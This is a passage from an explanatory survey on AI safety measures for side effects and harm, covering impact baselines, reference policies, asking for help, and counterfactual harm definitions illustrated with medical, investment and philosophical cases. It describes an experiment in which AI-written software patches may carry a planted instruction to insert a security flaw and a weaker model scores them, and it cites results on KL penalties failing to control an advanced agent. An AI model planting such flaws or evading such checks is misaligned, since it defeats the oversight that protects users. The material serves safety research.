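The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. Each square is a possible state of the world. People most want the world to be at one randomly placed square and most want to avoid another, and the reward depends on the distance to each. Because of past human effort, the world usually starts within about ten steps of the good square. If nobody deploys the agent, people move the world a step closer to that square 80% of the time until it gets there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, because a state chosen without regard to people's preferences is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one. Losing half the baseline value is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, and a value of 0.78 or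 less is 0.9-catastrophic.

The same numbers show how much a no-op can differ from non-deployment. The deployed agent controls every move in this grid, so an agent that always chose "stay" would keep the world in its starting state and prevent people from improving it. It would achieve about 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic.

The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, but describe a contrived exception in which the world starts near the bad square and human activity tends to make things worse, so the baseline value is negative. If it were −4, the threshold for 0.5-catastrophic performance would be −2, and an agent that improved the outcome to −3 would count as catastrophic. A less contrived problem arises when the world faces disaster without the agent, for example from an asteroid. If the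 baseline value were only 0.1 and the orthogonal value 0, an agent that achieved 0.05 would be 0.5-catastrophic, although it had made almost no difference.

Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks, to argue that a drop from 7.8 to 0 is a catastrophe, which is hard to see on an abstract grid. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city in a world with a billion cells and 440 kinds of block. Twelve symbols of Python are enough to specify a uniformly random world, which would almost certainly contain no city. They think it very unlikely that any program of twelve symbols or fewer could describe a city the player wants, or one the player detests. The orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of the city, but is still far better than the worst case. The argument is informal, and someone could construct a programming language in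 which the ideal city has the shortest description, but they regard such languages as pathological.

Comparing expected values avoids the problem of chaos, because a change in the weather doesn't affect V if the designer doesn't care about it. But the comparison requires knowing the designer's true preferences, and an agent that already knew those would hardly need an impact penalty. The definition is better suited to analysing how much damage a misaligned agent could do. Anyone who applies it also has to decide whether the world without the agent contains a rival.

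### Substitutes for inaction

For the car, the obvious substitute for doing nothing is a policy that keeps it on the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this but expect it to be hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues say that experts can sometimes design a safe policy by hand, though this takes time. When the reference action comes from a policy, the method in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* searches for a safer policy. Any feasible policy can serve as the reference, so the result may still be dangerous if the reference was reckless. Conversely, Marklund and colleagues note that an agent can do worse than a very good reference policy without being detrimental.

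Designers often have many examples of acceptable behaviour but no explicit safe policy. They can train a model to predict what a trusted person would do and penalise the agent for departing from the prediction. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail to control an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals ln(1/p) if the agent is certain to choose an action that the reference gives probability p. If the reference were the trusted policy itself, p would be 0 for an action the person would never take, and the penalty would be infinite. But a predictive model in an unfamiliar situation may be unable to rule that action out. If it assigns a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is only about 6.9, and a large enough reward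 outweighs it. The paper proposes a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Another option is to defer to the human directly. Marklund and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal whose baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that when some mistakes are irreparable, an agent must in general either ask a mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that a standard online learner could learn, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking at a rate that approaches zero over time. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts by itself when the situation resembles ones it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise.

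Doing almost as well as the mentor may not be good enough, because a mentor who avoids catastrophe with 99.9% probability in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds. The model also fixes the mentor's policy in advance, so it leaves out any loss of skill like the one the Polish doctors may have suffered. Deferring also takes time, and a driver who has stopped watching the road can't take over safely half a second before a bend.

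A weaker policy is easier to obtain than a safe one. Researchers often use random actions as the zero point for an agent's score, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the effects of random actions vary with the environment. An agent acting at random in Minecraft would hardly affect a city, but steering at random on a winding road is no safer than doing nothing.

Overman and Bayati instead use a baseline action that is less ambitious than the others. In their main experiment, an AI writes three patches for each of 300 software problems, and the baseline is a low-effort patch written in at most four rounds of tool use. The most thorough patch has a 50% chance of carrying an instruction to plant a security flaw. A weaker model scores each patch in ten calls, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these scores and the baseline patch's scores. Always choosing the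 baseline solved 12% of the problems and never let a planted flaw through. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29%, but 55% of the chosen patches were compromised. With a target of 10% compromised patches, the method let through 9.7% and solved 15.3% of the problems.

In a second experiment, an AI agent played text adventures that had no "do nothing" action. Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline, and counted only violations beyond that minimum. The baseline therefore counts as harmless, even where every option is bad. Their guarantee depends on this because the method raises the penalty weight after each loss, and a large enough weight forces the agent to choose the baseline. If the baseline did damage 20% of the time, raising the weight could not guarantee a damage rate of 10%.

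The no-op in Overman and Bayati's gridworld comes close to breaking this assumption. An agent crosses a grid inhabited by several species, and its baseline action is to stay where it is. Any animals in the square where it ends its move count as harmed, so waiting in an occupied square also does harm. Over 70 steps in summer, when animals were most numerous, an agent with a fixed penalty weight waited up to 24 steps in one place and caused 88 units of harm, while an agent with an adjustable weight waited at most 14 steps and caused 61. They attribute the difference to the fixed weight.

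Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline patch in the software experiment, and the rate of compromised patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%, against a target of 10%. This offers limited reassurance, because only one of the three patches could ever be compromised and the method got immediate feedback whenever it chose a bad one. They acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. On the winding road, a controller with a bad baseline might crash at its first mistake.

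## Harm measured against a default action

An impact penalty measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, regardless of who gains or loses, whereas a definition of harm compares outcomes for a particular person. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held account, and Wingårdh, who rejects it, agrees that counterfactual accounts are dominant.

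The account concerns overall harm. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has harmed you in one respect but benefited you overall. The account is simple, and it explains how death can harm people who feel nothing afterwards, because it compares the life they had with the longer life they would otherwise have had.

Carlson's main objection is that the account can be a bad guide to action. Suppose you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, and hitting board 2 wins $100. Suppose also that if you hadn't hit board 1 you would have hit the ring, and if you hadn't hit board 2 you would have missed everything. The account then implies that hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, yet you have no reason to aim at board 2.

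The problem arises because each throw is compared with a different alternative, worth $1,200 in one case and nothing in the other. If both throws are compared with not throwing, board 1 benefits you by $1,000 and board 2 by $100. Richens and colleagues build a fixed alternative of this kind into their definition and call it the default action. Carlson doubts that making harm relative to a stated alternative saves the philosophical account, because it is then hard to explain why harm gives people reasons to act. This is less of a problem for a designer than for a philosopher, since the designer mainly needs to be able to compare options with one another.

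### From the account to a formula

To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues need to know what would have happened to the same person under the default action. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations with random inputs that relates each variable to its causes. In the simplest case, the model has one equation for the outcome, y = f(a, x, e), where a is the action, x is the context (such as a patient's medical history), and e is everything else that affects the outcome (such as an undetected allergy). Anyone who knew e could calculate the outcome of every action for that patient.

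Let U be the person's utility and ā the default action. The harm done by action a, once outcome y has occurred, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The observed outcome gives some information about e, which the model uses to calculate the probability of each outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The formula then averages the person's losses compared with those outcomes. Because of the max, a possible gain counts as zero and can't cancel a possible loss. Before anyone acts, the expected harm is the average of h over the outcomes that the action might have.

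The standard example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. In the model, half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, and robustness is independent of both the allergy and resistance to treatment 1. The table gives the survivors among 100 typical patients.

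| | Of 50 who would survive untreated | Of 50 who would die untreated | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no treatment as the default. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but may or may not have been robust. There is a 50% chance that this patient would have survived untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is also the share of patients who are both robust and allergic (0.5 × 0.2).

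A trial comparing survival rates would find no difference between the treatments. The figure of 0.1 depends on the allergy being as common among robust patients as among the others, which survival rates can't confirm.

### Weighing harm against benefit

Richens and colleagues define expected benefit in the same way, by counting gains instead of losses. Their Theorem 1 connects the two:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[benefit] − E[harm]

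The gain minus the loss equals the difference between two utilities, so on average, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected difference in utility. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both therefore add 0.3 to the survival rate. An agent that maximises expected utility will always accept more harm in exchange for an equal increase in benefit.

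To make an agent more reluctant, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from its utility. The result is the harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

Since the utility already counts each unit of harm once, the agent accepts another unit only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. In every 100 patients, it benefits 15 more than treatment 1 does and harms 5 more. An agent prefers it if λ is below 2, because three more patients benefit for each additional patient harmed. With a higher λ, the agent chooses treatment 1, and ten more patients in every 100 die.

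A patient who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer treatment 1 over the original treatment 2, because her chance is 80% with either. The weight λ expresses an ethical rule about causing deaths, which she may not share. Richens and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that doctors would favour treatment 1, because deaths under it are caused by the disease, while deaths under treatment 2 are caused by the doctor.

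The alternative is interventionist harm, which compares average outcomes rather than outcomes for each individual. The two treatments are equal on this measure. Sawant and Stensrud favour it in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025). They compare three tuberculosis treatments in pairs using counterfactual harm, and the resulting ranking is circular. This can't happen if every treatment is compared with the same default, because each treatment then has a single expected harm.

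Designers can also limit harm instead of weighting it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies tools that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers. It compares the expert using the tool with the same expert working alone, and counts harm when the tool turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The designer sets an upper limit on average harm and looks for settings of the tool that stay below it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the harm rate, the proportion of people who end up worse off, from the harm value, the average size of their losses. The two are equal when the only outcomes are survival and death, but in other cases the rate counts a day's headache the same as a permanent injury.

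### The investment assistant

People often try to make an agent cautious by penalising risk. To show how this differs from penalising harm, Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, and therefore the return, by any K from 0 to 20. It can instead make a trade that adds $10 to whatever the return would have been, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

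| Action | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | about $158 |
| Make the trade | $110 | $100 | 0 |
| Cancel | $80 | 0 | about $51 |

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus ρ times the variance of the return, where ρ is the assistant's aversion to risk. When ρ is below 0.003125, the assistant multiplies the investment by a factor that falls to 1.6 as ρ rises to that threshold. Above the threshold, it cancels the investment. It never makes the trade, even though the trade would leave Alice $10 better off however the market moved. At the threshold, the trade scores 110 − 31.25 = 78.75 and cancelling scores 80. The 31.25 penalty comes entirely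 from market swings that Alice would have faced anyway.

Whether "never" is true depends on the numbers chosen. If the trade added $20, it would score 88.75 at the threshold and the assistant would make it. But a sufficiently risk-averse assistant would still cancel, because the variance penalty applies equally to losses the assistant causes and losses that happen regardless.

The harm-averse assistant maximises expected return minus λ times expected harm. It never cancels, because the trade has a higher expected return and no harm. When λ is below about 11.9, it multiplies the investment by 20, and above that it makes the trade. It does not lower Alice's expected return at any λ. The same holds in general whenever the default is available. The default has no harm, so its score is its expected utility, and any action that beats this score must have at least that much expected utility before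 the penalty.

However, an assistant that avoids harm in this sense can still take large risks. At λ = 10, the assistant counts every dollar of harm eleven times, but it still multiplies Alice's investment by 20 and leaves her with a 16% chance of losing money on a huge scale. The large average benefit outweighs the harm because the example treats dollars as utility. If Alice would much rather avoid ruin than gain another thousand dollars, her utility function has to include that preference, because λ does not account for it.

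### What Theorems 2 to 4 prove

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in a given environment if an agent that maximises it could choose a strictly harmful action.

By Theorem 2, harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful when λ is above zero. If another action had less harm than the chosen one and at least as much utility, its harm-penalised utility would be higher, and the agent would have chosen it instead.

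The other two theorems concern what the paper calls factual objectives, which are averages of some score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. They include expected utility and the ordinary rewards of reinforcement learning, even rewards learned from human feedback. Theorem 3 states that for an agent maximising the user's own utility, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions that makes this objective strictly harmful. In the proof, the default action and another action have equal expected utility, but the other action helps some people and hurts others. The agent is indifferent between the two, so it may choose the harmful one.

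Adjusting the score can fix this case, but it is not a general solution. Designers who know about the allergy could count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, and the agent would then choose treatment 1. But by Theorem 4, for any factual objective, some such change makes that objective strictly harmful.

For example, suppose the disease changes so that treatment 1 now cures everyone who would have died untreated, but kills 20 of the 50 who would have survived. The survival rate is still 80% with treatment 1 and 50% without treatment. But treatment 1's expected harm has risen from 0 to 0.2, while treatment 2's is still 0.1, so treatment 1 is now the strictly harmful choice. The adjusted score still favours it, even if the agent retrains in the new environment, because none of the survival rates has changed. Reversing the adjustment would make the agent choose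 wrongly in the original environment instead.

The theorems assume that, for any two actions, the user prefers the best outcome of each to the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this assumption. Theorem 4 also requires at least two actions besides the default, and its proof does not let the agent simply take the default. Without that restriction, an objective that rewards only the default action would be a trivial exception. It is never strictly harmful, since the default does no harm compared with itself, but an agent that pursued it would never do anything useful.

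Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with factual objectives are guaranteed to become harmful after certain changes. The theorems prove that such a change exists, but not how likely it is or whether a harm-averse agent would notice it. Survival rates are the same before and after the change, so an agent that learned only from those rates couldn't tell that treatment 1 had become dangerous, whatever its objective. Theorem 2 protects the patient only if the agent has the correct causal model of the new environment. In practice an agent would have to use its own model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a related quantity as the harm of a decision compared with a baseline decision, according to the AI's internal model.

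All four theorems take the default action as given. Richens and colleagues leave its choice to the practitioner, who also has to choose the control treatment in a trial, while Beckers and colleagues start from a default level of utility. The choice of default action can change which treatment counts as more harmful. If treatment 2 is the default, its expected harm is zero, and treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.16, because 16% of patients would survive with treatment 2 and die with treatment 1. An agent with any positive λ would then prescribe treatment 2, which causes allergic deaths.

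### Choosing a drug dose

To try the method on a more realistic model, Richens and colleagues looked for the best dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took their curve of average improvement from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five trials. The improvement over placebo peaks at about 10.4 points on a scale of symptom severity, at 19.3 milligrams a day. Richens and colleagues used the improvement in symptoms as the patient's utility and a dose of zero as the default.

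With λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. Lower doses can halve expected harm while reducing the average improvement by only 0.2%, or reduce harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by 2%. The average improvement changes little with dose near its peak, so the last few milligrams add almost nothing to it. But in the model they make the drug's effect more variable, which increases the chance that a patient ends up worse off than without it.

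These percentages illustrate the method and shouldn't guide prescriptions. Richens and colleagues take the model's spread from Crippa and Orsini's variances, which describe uncertainty about the average curve, and treat it as differences between patients. Even so, the formula gives an expected harm of only about 0.005 points at the peak dose, compared with an average improvement of 10.4, so a 90% reduction removes very little harm. Richens and colleagues also assume for simplicity that the curve's two coefficients are independent. Crippa and Orsini found a strong negative correlation between them, and including it would make the expected harm practically zero.

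The utility function also leaves out side effects, which are a common reason to prefer a lower dose. Newer evidence suggests that the curve flattens at a much lower dose. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies of aripiprazole with 3,228 participants and estimated that 10.2 milligrams a day achieves 95% of the maximum effect. Other ways of fitting the curve put the plateau between 10 and 20 milligrams. If the lower estimate is right, a doctor has a good reason to stay well below 17.3 milligrams even without giving harm any extra weight.

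### How harm differs from impact

Harm-penalised utility looks much like the reward that Krakovna and colleagues give an agent after subtracting an impact penalty. Both start with a measure of success and subtract a weighted comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but the two penalties count different things. An agent that breaks a vase nobody cares about harms no one but may incur an impact penalty. Curing a patient also does no harm, even though it changes the world a great deal.

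In the river-gate example, the AI's plan reduces farm A's harvest by 1 tonne compared with an untouched gate and increases farm B's by 2. The harm is therefore 1 tonne if the AI serves A and zero if it serves B. An impact penalty that counts every difference in the harvests would give a deviation of 3, so B's gain would count as a further reason not to act. A penalty that counted only lost tonnes would give 1, the same as the harm to A. The harm formula covers a single person, so a designer who wanted to limit harm to both farms would have to decide how to combine their losses.

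The formula also requires that person's utility function, whereas an impact penalty does not. The utility function lets an agent recognise that rescuing a trapped person is worth breaking a vat, but an impact penalty may at least keep the agent from breaking things whose value nobody thought to specify.

The two approaches are more alike when an agent makes a series of decisions. Richens and colleagues outline a version for reinforcement learning that compares each step's reward with the reward standard treatment would give from the patient's current state. This is like a stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts, with standard treatment in place of the no-op, and it has the same problem with delayed effects.

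Suppose a drug improves every patient's condition by 2 points this week but causes 20% of them to relapse and lose 5 points next week. The standard treatment is to give nothing, and the weight on harm, λ, is 4. The drug adds 1 point on average over the two weeks. Judged as a single decision, it leaves one patient in five worse off by 3 points, so its expected harm is 0.6. Its harm-penalised utility is therefore 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and the agent withholds it.

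When harm is measured step by step, the drug does none in the first week, because every patient feels better than they would without it. In the second week the agent gives nothing, which is also the default, so the relapse happens in both the actual and the counterfactual outcome. The harm is zero again, so the drug scores 1 and the agent gives it. The relapses reduce the agent's ordinary reward, but λ never applies to them.

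## Which default action? Omission, preemption and preventing worse

The harm figures for the drugs and for Alice's investment depended on a default action that the analyst had already chosen. Philosophers have devised short cases in which this choice is difficult, many of them originally as objections to the counterfactual comparative account. Richens and colleagues work through several in their appendices and conclude that the account survives if whoever asks about harm also specifies the default action and, where necessary, which causal paths to count.

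### Omission

Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, so the counterfactual account implies that she harms him. Most people would say that she merely fails to benefit him.

The causal model has two variables. A is 1 if Alice hands over the clubs, and Y is 1 if Bob ends up with them, so Y = A. Bob's utility equals Y. Suppose Alice keeps her clubs. If keeping them is also the default, the actual and counterfactual outcomes are the same, and the harm is 0. Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid. The default is then that she hands over the clubs, and keeping them does a harm of 1. Bob's payment doesn't appear in the equations and affects the harm only by changing the default.

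Custom can have the same effect as a contract. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer leaves a waiter no tip. It sounds natural to say that the customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in a European country where no one expects a tip.

Some defenders of the counterfactual account keep the original verdict and try to make it easier to accept. Justin Klocksiem distinguishes between there being harm and an agent's having done harm, which would allow Bob to suffer a harm that Alice did not do. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Doing Harm*, raise three sets of problems for this approach. Neil Feit argues that harm should play a more limited role in ethics than philosophers usually assume, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. Feit's position would also be awkward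 for a designer who penalises harm in order to treat hurting people differently from not helping them. If every withheld benefit is a harm, the penalty applies to every missed chance to help.

### Preemption

Alice robs Bob of his clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him of them a moment later. Bob loses the clubs either way, so the counterfactual account implies that Alice does not harm him. In Carlson's example, one person punches another, who would otherwise have suffered a worse injury from a baseball bat, and the account implies that the punch benefits the person punched.

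Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, E be 1 if Eve does, and B be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. His utility is B, and the equations are:

E = 1 − A

B = (1 − A)(1 − E)

In the actual case, A = 1, so E = 0 and B = 0. Under the default action, A = 0, Eve steps in, and B is again 0, so the harm is 0.

Alice's action reaches Bob along two paths, directly (A → B) and through Eve (A → E → B). Richens and colleagues therefore define a path-specific harm, in which the default action takes effect only along the set of paths g that the analyst has chosen to count:

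h<sub>g</sub>(a, x, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā,g</sub> = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The only change from the ordinary harm formula is in Y<sub>ā,g</sub>. To calculate it, the analyst sets the action to ā along the paths in g and keeps the actual values along the others. The formula gives the total harm if g contains every path, and the direct harm if g contains only A → B.

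To find the direct harm to Bob, we block the path from Alice to Eve. Eve then does nothing, as in the actual case, so E stays at 0. With A = 0, Bob keeps his clubs and B = 1. The direct harm is 1 − 0 = 1, the full value of the clubs.

Leaving out a path doesn't always involve a moral judgement. If the untreated patients in a badly designed trial receive extra care, a researcher who wants to know what the drug does by itself has a good reason to leave out the path from treatment through that care. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) applies the idea to whole populations by splitting the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off into a direct and an indirect part. This could help a decision maker limit a drug's side effects while improving outcomes.

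Feit answers preemption differently, arguing that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. Bob would still have his clubs if Alice hadn't robbed him and Eve hadn't planned to, so the robbery and the plan together harm him. *Plural harm* expresses doubt that this approach can solve the problem satisfactorily. Even if it can, it attributes the harm to a group of events, whereas an agent choosing an action needs to know what harm that action does.

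### Preventing worse

The hardest test for path-specific harm is a pair of stories that Richens and colleagues adapt from *Causal Accounts of Harming* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2022). In the first, two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following Bob, who has $2. Alice steals $1, which deters Eve, who would otherwise have stolen both dollars. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, but she has a clear shot at Bob and kills him painlessly.

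Intuitively, Alice harms Bob by stealing from him but doesn't harm him by shooting him. However, the causal model is the same. Let R be 1 if Alice acts and T be 1 if Eve does. Bob's outcome Y is 2 if neither acts, 1 if Alice does and 0 if Eve does:

T = 1 − R

Y = R + 2(1 − R)(1 − T)

The actual values are R = 1, T = 0 and Y = 1. If Alice does nothing, Eve acts and Y = 0, so the total harm is 0 and the benefit is 1. If we block the path through Eve, T stays at 0 and Y = 2, so the direct harm is 1. The numbers are the same for the theft and the shooting.

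Richens and colleagues get the two intuitive verdicts by using direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. They justify this by Alice's reason for acting, since she shot Bob to stop Eve from torturing him. But if Alice had stolen the dollar only to save Bob's other one, the same reasoning would make total harm the right measure and the theft harmless. The model would be unchanged, because Alice's motive isn't one of its variables. Her motive affects the answer only because the analyst uses it to choose which paths to count.

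Using only direct harm or only total harm would make an agent behave badly in some cases. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives an example that shows the problem with direct harm. A distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and someone pushes the pedestrian out of the way, which leaves the pedestrian with a skinned knee. Let the pedestrian's utility be 10 if unhurt, 9 with a skinned knee and 0 if the car hits. The total harm of the push is 0, but the direct harm is 1, because direct harm leaves out the effect of the push on the collision. An agent that subtracts ten times the direct harm from the pedestrian's utility scores the push at 9 − 10 = −1 and doing nothing at 0, so it lets the car hit the pedestrian. An agent that used total harm would push, but it would also incur no penalty for robbing someone if a thief was about to take more from them.

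### Where the moral judgement goes

Richens and colleagues don't regard these choices as a defect. Nobody can say whether a drug is effective without comparing it with something, such as a placebo or another drug, and they think the same is true of harm. The question "was this harmful?" seems complete only because the context usually implies a comparison. Two people who use the same causal model, utility function, default and paths will get the same number, so if their answers differ, they can find out which input they disagree about.

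As in the dispute over the missed tumour, identifying the source of the disagreement doesn't resolve it. A researcher chooses a control treatment according to what they want to learn, but a court has to decide whether Alice owes Bob anything. In the golf example, the analyst chose the default by first deciding what she owed him, so the harm can't also explain why she owed it. This is a serious problem for philosophers who hope to derive duties from facts about harm. A designer can take the duties from law or professional rules, but then has to supply them for every kind of decision the agent makes.

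*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* looks for a principled way to choose the comparison. It holds that situations raise questions about what is good for a person, and that only some of the available acts are relevant alternatives for answering them. It argues that the standard account goes wrong by evaluating every act by the same criterion. The verdict on this account also depends on first identifying the right question.

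### A default utility and actual causation

Beckers and colleagues set a default level of utility, d, for the person instead of a default action for the agent. They also use a broader definition of a cause, under which an action can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. An action x with the actual outcome o harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: The person's utility in o is below d.
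- H2: There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that taking x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

- H3: The person's utility in o is no higher than in o″, the outcome that x′ would really have produced.

The difference between o′ and o″ comes from the definition of actual causation, which Halpern developed for cases like preemption. To test whether x caused o, the analyst may change the action while holding some variables at their actual values. Of the two outcomes, only o′ can depend on holding variables fixed in this way.

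In the robbery, let d be Bob's utility with his clubs. The robbery leaves him below d, so H1 holds. If we hold Eve at "does not rob" and change Alice's action, Bob keeps his clubs, so H2 holds. If we change Alice's action without holding Eve fixed, Bob is no better off than he actually is, so H3 holds. Alice therefore strictly harms him. The table applies both definitions to the main cases, with the default utility set to the utility of having the clubs in the robbery, keeping both dollars in the theft and surviving in the shooting.

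| Case | Total harm | Direct harm | Verdict of H1–H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her own clubs | 0 | 0 | No harm |
| Alice keeps clubs Bob has paid for | 1 | 1 | Strict harm |
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | 0 | 1 | Strict harm |
| Alice steals $1, Eve would have stolen $2 | 0 | 1 | Harm, but not strict |
| Alice shoots Bob, Eve would have tortured him | 0 | 1 | Harm, but not strict |

The theft and the shooting again get the same verdict. The analyst could make H1 fail, and so make the shooting harmless, by lowering d to the utility of a quick death on the grounds that Bob could expect nothing better. The analyst makes this judgement when setting the default utility, whereas Richens and colleagues make it when choosing paths.

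H2 considers every available alternative, not only the one that would have happened. Philosophers usually state the counterfactual account as a comparison between an event and the closest possible world in which it doesn't occur, as Hanna (2015) does in *Harm*. Suppose an attacker sprays tear gas in one of a victim's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. The closest world is worse for the victim, so the account implies that the attack did no harm. Beckers and colleagues also compare the attack with leaving the victim alone, which correctly identifies it as harmful.

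The verdict then depends on which alternatives the model contains. In a case discussed by Seana Shiffrin, a rescuer pulls a drowning woman from a river and breaks her arm. If the only other option in the model is to let her drown, the rescue does no harm. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact, the verdict depends on the default utility. The rescuer harms her if the default is the utility of being safe and uninjured, but not if it is the utility of drowning. Beckers and colleagues consider the lower default quite defensible, because someone who is drowning presumably cares about surviving at all.

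Their sequel, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), turns the definition into an amount. If x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The default utility limits the amount of harm. Suppose a waiter could expect a $10 tip and a rich customer could easily have left $1,000. If we measure utility in dollars, the customer does a harm of 10 by leaving nothing, because the waiter had no reason to expect the other $990.

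### Objections in both directions

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful. A doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the harm is zero only because the prescription is being compared with itself. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is implicitly comparing it with no treatment, and with that default the harm is above zero.

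This reply works for anyone free to choose another default, but Beckers and colleagues also object to this kind of freedom. They want a principled method for picking causal paths, because an analyst who can pick the paths can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers already choose paths this way when they study treatment effects.

They also present a case that is a problem for actual causation. A soldier is drowning, and his officer, who has a duty to help if he can, decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried to rescue him, a different sharpshooter would have shot the soldier instead. The officer's decision made no difference to whether the soldier died, and intuitively it did no harm.

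To apply H2, we can hold the other sharpshooter at "does not shoot", his actual behavior, and have the officer attempt the rescue. The soldier then survives, so the officer's decision is an actual cause of his death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, or the man who shot the soldier wouldn't have harmed him either. All three conditions therefore hold, and the officer counts as strictly harming the soldier. Holding Eve back gave the right verdict on Alice, but the same operation gives the wrong verdict here. Richens and colleagues get both cases right by blocking a path in one but not the other. Beckers and colleagues distrust the freedom to make that choice.

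A default utility also applies to everyone whose actions affect the person. Suppose Eve will rob Bob unless he is carrying a golf club, and Alice, who doesn't know this, keeps her clubs instead of giving Bob one. For Eve to count as harming Bob, the default utility d must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because he would have been safe with a club. Default actions avoid this because the analyst can set a different one for each of them.

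A harm can also go uncounted when someone later makes up for it. Bob has $1, Alice steals $50 through his credit card, and Eve gives him $50 out of pity, so he ends up with $1. If d is the utility of having $1, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To count the whole $50, the default would have to be $51, which Bob never had reason to expect. The path-specific formula gives a harm of $50 if we hold Eve's gift fixed.

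Richens and colleagues take the sequel to define an action's harm as the most harm it does relative to any alternative. In the earlier treatment example, this gives treatment 1 an expected harm of 0.16, the same as when treatment 2 is the default. They object that doctors normally measure a medicine's harms against a placebo, and treatment 1 kills nobody. But comparing with every alternative has the advantage of counting a refusal to treat as harmful. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, although half the patients die. Under the largest-harm rule, refusing to treat has an expected harm of 0.46, because 46 of every 100 patients would die untreated but survive with at least one of the treatments.

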